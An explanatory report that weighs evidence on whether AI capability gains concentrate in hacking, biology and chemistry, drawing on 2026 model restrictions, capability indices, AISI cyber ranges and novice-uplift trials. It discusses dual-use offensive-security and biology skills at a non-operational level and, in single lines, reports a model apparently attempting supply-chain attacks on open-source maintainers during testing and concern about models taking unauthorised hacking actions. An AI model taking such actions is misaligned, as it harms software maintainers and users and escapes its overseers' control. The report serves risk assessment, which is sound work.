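# Why AI Capability Gains Might Concentrate in Hacking, Biology and Chemistry

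## What the claim says and what it could mean

General-purpose AI models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Each generation tends to be better than the last at most of these at once. Several times in 2026, the companies that build the strongest models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, finished a new model and then restricted who could use it or what they could use it for. They did so because of a small part of what the models could do, which was breaking into software and, less often, biology and chemistry. This raised the suspicion that AI progress concentrates in hazardous domains, meaning fields in which people can also use skill to cause serious harm.

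In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional skill at computer security (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). In June it announced a successor for general use, Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass requests about security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

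More such cases followed in the autumn. OpenAI reserved the strongest security features of its Astra model for a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted security experts (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*), and about two weeks later Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that it was available to everyone. On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted better safeguards against misuse and against the model itself taking unauthorised actions such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

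Developers took precautions over biology earlier. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert advisers. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than seeing a model write working attacks on real software, so the precautions in the two fields do not reflect the same kind of finding.

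### How a model gets its abilities

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Bengio and colleagues write that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Nobody picks the resulting skills one by one. A model gets better at predicting program code or a chemistry paper partly by learning some of what the code does or the paper explains.

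The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, the developer's system rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded outputs more likely. Sometimes the reward is based on the preferences of human judges. For mathematics and programming, it can be a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic check determines whether the answer is right, without a person or another model judging it.

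The last ingredient is computation at the time of use. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each request and write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this extra computation and from training after the pretraining stage, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. How well a model does on a hard task therefore depends partly on how much computation the tester uses.

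### Three readings of "gains concentrate"

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so researchers speak of general capability, the single dimension along which models tend to improve on most tests at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Epoch AI compares the idea to an IQ test. The claim that gains concentrate in hacking could mean any of the following.

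Excess growth means that skill in one domain rises faster than general capability predicts. Proportional growth means that the skill rises as fast as general capability predicts. Threshold crossing is proportional growth that reaches a level where serious harm becomes possible.

An invented example shows how much these interpretations differ. Suppose we score an older and a newer model on hacking and contract drafting, using the same scale as for general capability. Suppose also that serious harm becomes possible once a model scores 130 in hacking, but that no score in contract drafting makes it possible.

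| Reading | General capability | Hacking | Contract drafting | Does hacking reach 130? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess growth | 100 → 110 | 100 → 125 | 100 → 110 | No |
| Proportional growth | 100 → 110 | 100 → 110 | 100 → 110 | No |
| Threshold crossing | 125 → 135 | 125 → 135 | 125 → 135 | Yes |

Under excess growth, hacking gains 25 points where general capability predicts 10, but the newer model is still short of the harmful level. Under threshold crossing, hacking gains exactly as much as contract drafting but reaches the harmful level. Contract drafting has no such level, so the developer would restrict only the model's hacking. That restriction would make the news, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that hacking had improved faster.

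Detecting excess growth requires hacking scores and general scores for the same models over several generations. Growth in hacking is excessive if the gap between the two scores keeps widening, and proportional if the gap stays the same. This comparison cannot distinguish proportional growth from threshold crossing, because the gains are identical in both cases. That requires a measure outside the benchmarks, such as whether the model can break into realistic, defended systems, or how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have (called uplift). Excess growth and threshold crossing can also occur together. One more generation like the one in the table's first row would take the hacking score to 150, and fast growth would then explain why the dangerous level arrived early.

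Raw percentages are a poor guide to any of this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores climb as capability passes that difficulty. If a hacking benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2 (again invented numbers), and capability rises by ten points per generation from 120 to 150, the scores are 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Steady growth produces the jump from 12% to 50% as capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty, even though the jump looks like a breakthrough. So a report that models went from rarely succeeding at some attack to often succeeding is compatible with proportional growth.

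Epoch AI uses the same formula to score models within one domain. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the capability that best explains the model's results on, say, mathematics tests alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI also scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which is a serious limitation here. The scores can show a one-off jump, or one company's models moving from below par to above it in some field, but they cannot show that a field has been improving faster than the rest for years, because the scaling removes that difference.

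The companies' 2026 announcements are mostly about thresholds. Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks." OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Fried, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. These statements describe how good the models are at hacking but don't compare that with how much the models improved at anything else, so they aren't evidence for excess growth.

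They also depend on where a company draws its line. "Critical" is a category in OpenAI's risk policy, and OpenAI took time to decide whether Astra belonged in it. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the definition. A developer may well set its line below the point at which harm becomes likely. That is sensible for a safety policy, but it makes passing the line weak evidence of a threshold crossing in the sense defined above.

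A measured growth rate is also not enough to predict when AI will reach a specific capability threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made this point when it reported that the length of security tasks models complete on their own was doubling in a matter of months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Estimates of current capability can also change without the release of a new model. When AISI tested a later version of a model it had already assessed, the results were good enough to change its view of what the best systems can do.

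### Dual use, and why "hacking" and "biology" are each more than one skill

A skill is dual-use when the same ability serves both helpful and harmful ends. Software security is the clearest case. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made their model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls many cyber capabilities inherently dual-use and wants companies to weigh the benefit to defenders when they judge the risk. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of work on delivery vehicles for gene therapies, where the ability to predict the effect of a genetic change could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

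Restrictions on dual-use capabilities also hinder legitimate users. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would stop some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. Dual use also complicates measurement. A test of hacking skill usually also tests a skill that defenders want, so a rising score does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

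"Hacking" covers at least two abilities, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, for instance by reading its code for a line that mishandles memory. Exploit development is using a known weakness to make the software do something unauthorised, such as crash or run an attacker's commands. An attacker needs both, but a defender can do a lot with discovery alone, because someone who knows where a flaw is can often fix it. A working exploit also helps the defender by proving that a suspected flaw is real.

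Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them need not advance together. In early 2026 Carlini and colleagues judged Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero. Anyone who claims that "hacking skill" is growing fast therefore has to specify which of the two is growing. The fifteen or so public security benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered mostly measure exploit development, and it found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve. A full intrusion also takes other skills, such as moving from one machine to the next inside a network. AISI tests those skills in simulated company networks, but the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold.

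Biology capabilities divide differently, into knowledge and bench skill. Question-and-answer tests can measure knowledge, which includes facts, published methods, and the reasons an experiment might fail. Bench skill is the ability to make a procedure work with real materials, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people usually acquire it only through hands-on laboratory experience. The two overlap somewhat. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and they count this as a sign that models can pass on some tacit knowledge. Still, someone has to carry out the model's advice on a failed experiment, and that person also needs equipment and regulated materials, which the model's knowledge can't provide.

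It is harder to establish that AI has crossed a threshold in biology than in software. A tester can run an exploit against a copy of the target program and see whether it works. Testing a biological weapon the same way would be illegal, so researchers measure uplift on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and use the results to infer the uplift for weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that experts still disagree about whether AI would mainly help people who already have the expertise or open the field to novices. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology, and statements about "biology and chemistry" together often rest on evidence from biology.

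### The proposed causes

People have proposed four explanations for the pattern. The first is that as models get better at coding, reasoning and working independently, they also get better at hacking and laboratory science without anyone training them for it. The second is that reinforcement learning can improve a skill most where success can be checked automatically. The third is that training data rich in program code and scientific papers may give a model a head start in those fields. The fourth is that evaluators may study hacking and biology so much more closely than other skills that they notice gains there and miss equally large ones elsewhere.

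## Is hacking skill rising faster than general ability?

How much there is to explain depends on whether hacking skill has risen faster than other skills. Two kinds of measurement help answer this. Epoch AI's index puts models on one scale of capability and shows sudden jumps well. Time horizons express a model's skill in hours of human work, so we can compare the pace of progress in security and software engineering. Security skill rose at roughly the same pace as software engineering skill until early 2026, but in April two models scored well above the earlier security trend.

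### How Epoch AI scores security on its own

To rate a model, Epoch AI puts estimates of each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α into its scoring formula, then finds the capability C that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the model's predicted and actual scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. It intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

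Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a general capability of 150 and takes two security tests, both with a slope of 0.2. The easy test has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 150. For the easy test, the formula's exponent, −α(C − D), is −0.2 × (150 − 130) = −4, which gives a predicted score of 98%. For the hard test, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. If the model actually scores 99% and 73%, its security score is 155, five points above its general score, because the formula predicts those results for a capability of 155.

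Almost all the evidence for those five points comes from the hard test, where the score is 23 percentage points higher than expected. On the easy test the difference is one point, which a single badly worded question could account for. The easy test is also saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

In the spring of 2026, saturated tests helped obscure the gap in security skill between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models matched on a range of security tests, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI traces the disagreement partly to tests on which both models were already near the top score. It also found that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through development, which was about as good at security as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic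 gave its partners in April was much stronger, and newer tests with room for higher scores showed the difference.

The general index contains almost no security tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI. It added 34 security benchmarks, fitted all the benchmarks and models together, and re-estimated each model's capability from its security scores alone. Epoch AI's June analysis mentioned about fifteen benchmarks, so the 34 probably include parts of some test suites as separate benchmarks. Only one of the tests in that analysis, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. Epoch AI had to adjust some of the others before including them. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to exploit 898 real flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60–70% of them can lead to the result needed to pass. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as full marks, and it checked that other plausible ceilings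 would not change its findings.

Epoch AI rescales every domain to the general pace, so the Cyber ECI can show only departures from security's own trend, such as a model scoring far above the line earlier models followed.

### The jump of April 2026

Mythos Preview scored far above that line. Epoch AI estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in security scores since early 2025. On that trend, a model this good at security would have arrived around November 2026. The 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so it is fairly safe to say that both models beat the trend, but the size of each lead is much less certain.

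Much of the improvement came from tests in which a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. These included ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which use real flaws in widely used software, and SCONE-Bench, which uses 405 programs that thieves exploited on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network between 2020 and 2025. Some of the improvement also came from AISI's simulated networks.

Epoch AI is less sure about vulnerability discovery. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one case, and a hard one, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at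 discovery. The jump was therefore mainly in exploit development.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, released in June, improved only a little on Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of end-to-end operations by the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a less specialised Anthropic model. Two months is too short a gap to tell whether progress had slowed, but these results are no evidence that every new model would bring another jump as large as April's.

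Another gap in the argument for excess growth is that the seven-month lead is measured against the security trend, not against general capability. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the general trend, its security skill grew in proportion. The early version has no general score because too few of the general benchmarks cover it. The Cyber ECI therefore shows a jump in hacking skill, but it does not show how much of that jump was specific to hacking.

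### Skill in hours of human work

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that mainly studies software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses, to the model's successes and failures:

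chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7 and h is four hours, a one-hour task is h halved twice, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. The same model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, so published horizons can differ several-fold just because they use different success rates.

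Time horizons avoid the rescaling problem because they measure both security and software engineering tasks in hours of expert work. They are still a rough measure, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

AISI estimates horizons from self-contained security tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking into a prepared website. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same 80% standard to METR's software results over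 the same period and finds a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated how fast AI's offensive hacking ability is growing, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

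A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, and small differences in d compound:

| Estimate | Field | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Security | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's results, as calculated by AISI | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

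None of the security estimates shows faster growth than the software one. The fairest comparison is between 4.7 months for security and 4.2 for software, since both use the 80% standard and start in late 2024. That difference may not be real, because when AISI recalculated its figure leaving out one model at a time, it got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. The move from 8 months to 4.7 only brings security up to roughly the pace METR found for software. There is therefore no sign that hacking skill was rising faster than software skill before Mythos Preview.

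Software engineering is narrower than general ability, however. If the way developers train models favours both programming and hacking, the two could improve together while legal drafting or history fell behind, and comparing hacking with software engineering would not show that gap.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well past AISI's trend. AISI did not know whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The break may have been partly specific to security. In AISI's calculation from METR's data, including Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which suggests that the model was not far above the software trend. Security skill may therefore have grown faster than software skill in April, in line with the Cyber ECI. This is weak evidence, because one additional model cannot much change a trend fitted to many models, and AISI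 did not publish a security doubling time that includes Mythos Preview.

### Why the rates are uncertain

AISI's estimates at the top of the range rest on very few tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and it had particularly few timings for the six longest. Its estimated horizon could have been noticeably different if it had used six other long tasks.

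The tests also include too few tasks that the best models fail. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. If the rate never drops that far within the test, the data can set only a lower bound on the horizon, which is why AISI's error bars for these two models extend so far upwards.

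AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes, because without a limit models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do. It probably understates the newest models most, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens. The true doubling time in security could therefore be shorter than 4.7 months. Measurements in software may also understate the trend, so it is hard to say which way this biases the comparison between the two.

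In Lyptus Research's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Letting the same model work longer produced an increase equal to about ten months of progress, at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

Horizons from different test suites are even less comparable. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports an estimate from June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in security and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. Comparing those six minutes with the three hours that Lyptus Research measured for models released early the next year would imply a doubling time of under two months, which neither study found. The two studies used different tasks, and the 2025 study relied heavily on AI estimates of how long people would need. All of its longer tasks also came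 from capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

Saturation is now a general problem for measuring hacking skill. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months." OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in the autumn. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The perfect score alone doesn't show whether the model was slightly or vastly better than the test required.

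### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI tests whole attacks in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment.

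AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

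AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint.

With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce a gap this wide about a quarter of the time if both checkpoints had the same underlying chance of finishing The Last Ones. But the April checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI found it much stronger across other security tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A model's position on any trend line therefore depends on which checkpoint the evaluator received.

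Both ranges lacked defenders and the monitoring tools that companies commonly use, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and began building harder ranges.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route to a takeover, so the model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes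 and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

These results also need to be discounted somewhat. AISI had switched off the models' security safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

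When a test uses a single network with one or two decisive obstacles, a slightly better model can go from failing every time to succeeding almost every time. Zero Energy is good evidence of what the Astra models can do, but it can't show whether their hacking skill grew faster than their other abilities.

Hacking skill did not rise evenly either between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on individual challenges rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Evasion hardly changed even though it was the only one of the three categories with plenty of room to improve. Although an intruder in Zero Energy did not need this skill, an intruder in a monitored company would.

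### Which of the three readings fits

The evidence best fits hacking skill having risen in proportion to general ability up to February 2026, at least when general ability is measured by software engineering. To argue that hacking skill rose faster over that period, one would have to show that software engineering skill itself rose faster than general ability.

The best evidence that hacking skill is rising faster than general ability comes from April 2026. Mythos Preview was ahead of the security trend by any reasonable reading of Epoch AI's interval, but it seems to have been only slightly ahead of the software trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest in security since AISI began testing in 2023. But the evidence points to a one-off jump, mostly in exploit development, and AISI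 would not say that a new trend had begun.

Another way to look for such a jump is to compare the leading closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models tend to trail the closed ones, and if the closed models had made an extra jump in security, the lag should be longer there than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on the general index in May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in security for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that led open-weight models on the Cyber ECI.

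That is the expected pattern, but the two figures are five months apart, and the leading models changed in between. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a skill in which no one expects AI progress to concentrate. A long lag is therefore weak evidence that hacking is special.

The evidence from the autumn models is less clear. In OpenAI's own comparisons, GPT-6 Astra led in offensive security. It came third on an index of coding agents and, when the models could use tools, last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (noze gives both rankings). Astra seems disproportionately strong at hacking. But these results compare rival companies' models at one moment, and one company's focus on hacking could produce them even if hacking skill weren't growing faster than general ability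 across the industry.

General capability had also jumped by then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the general index in November, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. If the best models were improving unusually fast at most things, proportional growth would produce an unusually large improvement in hacking too.

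Threshold crossing has the most direct support because it depends on what people and models can now do, not on a comparison of growth rates. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports experiments with human participants. Even with the chatbots of 2025, novices and fairly skilled technical users could not complete some complex attack exercises. RAND judges that publicly available models now put those exercises within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, which leave out any help defenders get from AI, so they show an increase in attackers' abilities but not necessarily in successful attacks.

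How hard a target the models can hack is still in dispute. To reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, a model must work without step-by-step human help and either build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. But Irregular, which judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since a browser flaw is one part of an attack and a well-run network has other layers of defence.

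On balance, hacking skill appears to have grown mostly in proportion to general ability, and that growth has taken models past a threshold where they can hack some real systems. Exploit development is a probable exception, with a burst of faster growth in April 2026. We can say with some confidence that models have crossed the threshold for poorly defended systems, but published tests do not yet show that they have crossed it for networks with a security team that watches and responds.

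## Biology and chemistry: strong on paper, less clear at the bench

In biology and chemistry, evaluators mostly compare models with experts on the same questions, or compare how many novices complete a task with and without AI. Models have outscored experts on written biology questions since 2024. A large trial found no sign that models from mid-2025 helped novices finish a demanding series of laboratory tasks, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

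### Written questions and advice

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. To test scientific knowledge, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as designing an experiment or interpreting the output of a computational tool. The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

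In 2022 models scored about 40% below the biologists, with 23% of the available marks. They overtook the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models were 60% ahead, with about 61% of the marks. Models were slower to improve in chemistry, which AISI describes as "quickly catching up" without giving a separate figure. Some of the apparent lag may be because the chemists scored higher on their questions than the biologists did on theirs. A model that got 61% on both sets would be 60% ahead of the biologists but only 27% ahead of the chemists.

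Advice on experiments that have gone wrong is closer to what a person at the bench needs. On AISI's written troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024. By late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models took longer to match experts on questions about images. A novice may want to ask what a photograph of a dish or an instrument reading means, and until mid-2025 models answered such questions far worse than a PhD student. They then passed the experts on these questions too.

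AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI system grades each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the grading. For one virology task, people without expertise had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol with AI than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

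Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 does not make success 4.7 times as likely. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34%, which is 3.4 times as high. That is still a large effect, but it was measured on a written document.

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the solver has to pick out all the true ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Experts averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access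 to anything except AI or a colleague. The finding that o3 beat 94% of virologists comes from this test, and according to METR the questions were in the virologists' own specialties.

Models have since moved much further ahead of the experts. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in June.

But the score has hardly moved during 2026. Mythos Preview had already reached 57% in the spring, although Mythos 5 was the stronger model on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. The update itself raised Mythos 5's score by three points and lowered Claude Opus 5's by four, so the small differences between these models' scores mean little.

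If virology skill were growing faster than general capability, a generally stronger model should have pulled ahead on this test. None did, but this is only mild evidence against excess growth because the test may already be close to saturated, for instance if some of its answers are disputable. AISI's trends don't settle the question either, because they compare models with experts rather than with the models' other skills.

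### Novices at the computer

A capable model helps a novice only if the novice can get the right answer out of it and recognise that it is right. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They worked either with only the internet or with access to several leading models of 2025, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers they could compare.

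Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, experts scored 22%, and novices with only the internet scored 5%.

The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology, a model by itself scored 49%, experts 33%, and novices with AI 25%. Some participants probably overruled correct answers, since those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

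In one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, AI made no clear difference. Participants scored 53% with it and 58% without. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the exercise was based, so much of AI's help to novices may come from finding the right source. But the result is hard to interpret, because participants also received incomplete instructions and the models refused some requests.

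### Novices at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied the question in a wet lab, a laboratory for experiments with physical materials. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never done wet-lab work. Their task, making bacteria produce a harmless protein, took about three days. Five participants had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

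Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They present the study as a pilot, and some of its most useful results are observations. For example, an earlier version of the AI setup, which could handle audio and video, often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

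In a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for hazardous requests switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol.

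The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these serve as a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). So the trial offers no evidence that AI helped novices complete all three tasks.

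The trial also offers little evidence that AI failed to help. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 people against 31. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, about ten people in the AI group would be expected to finish for five in the internet group, and a trial of this size would detect that effect only 36% of the time. It would detect a tripling of the odds 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

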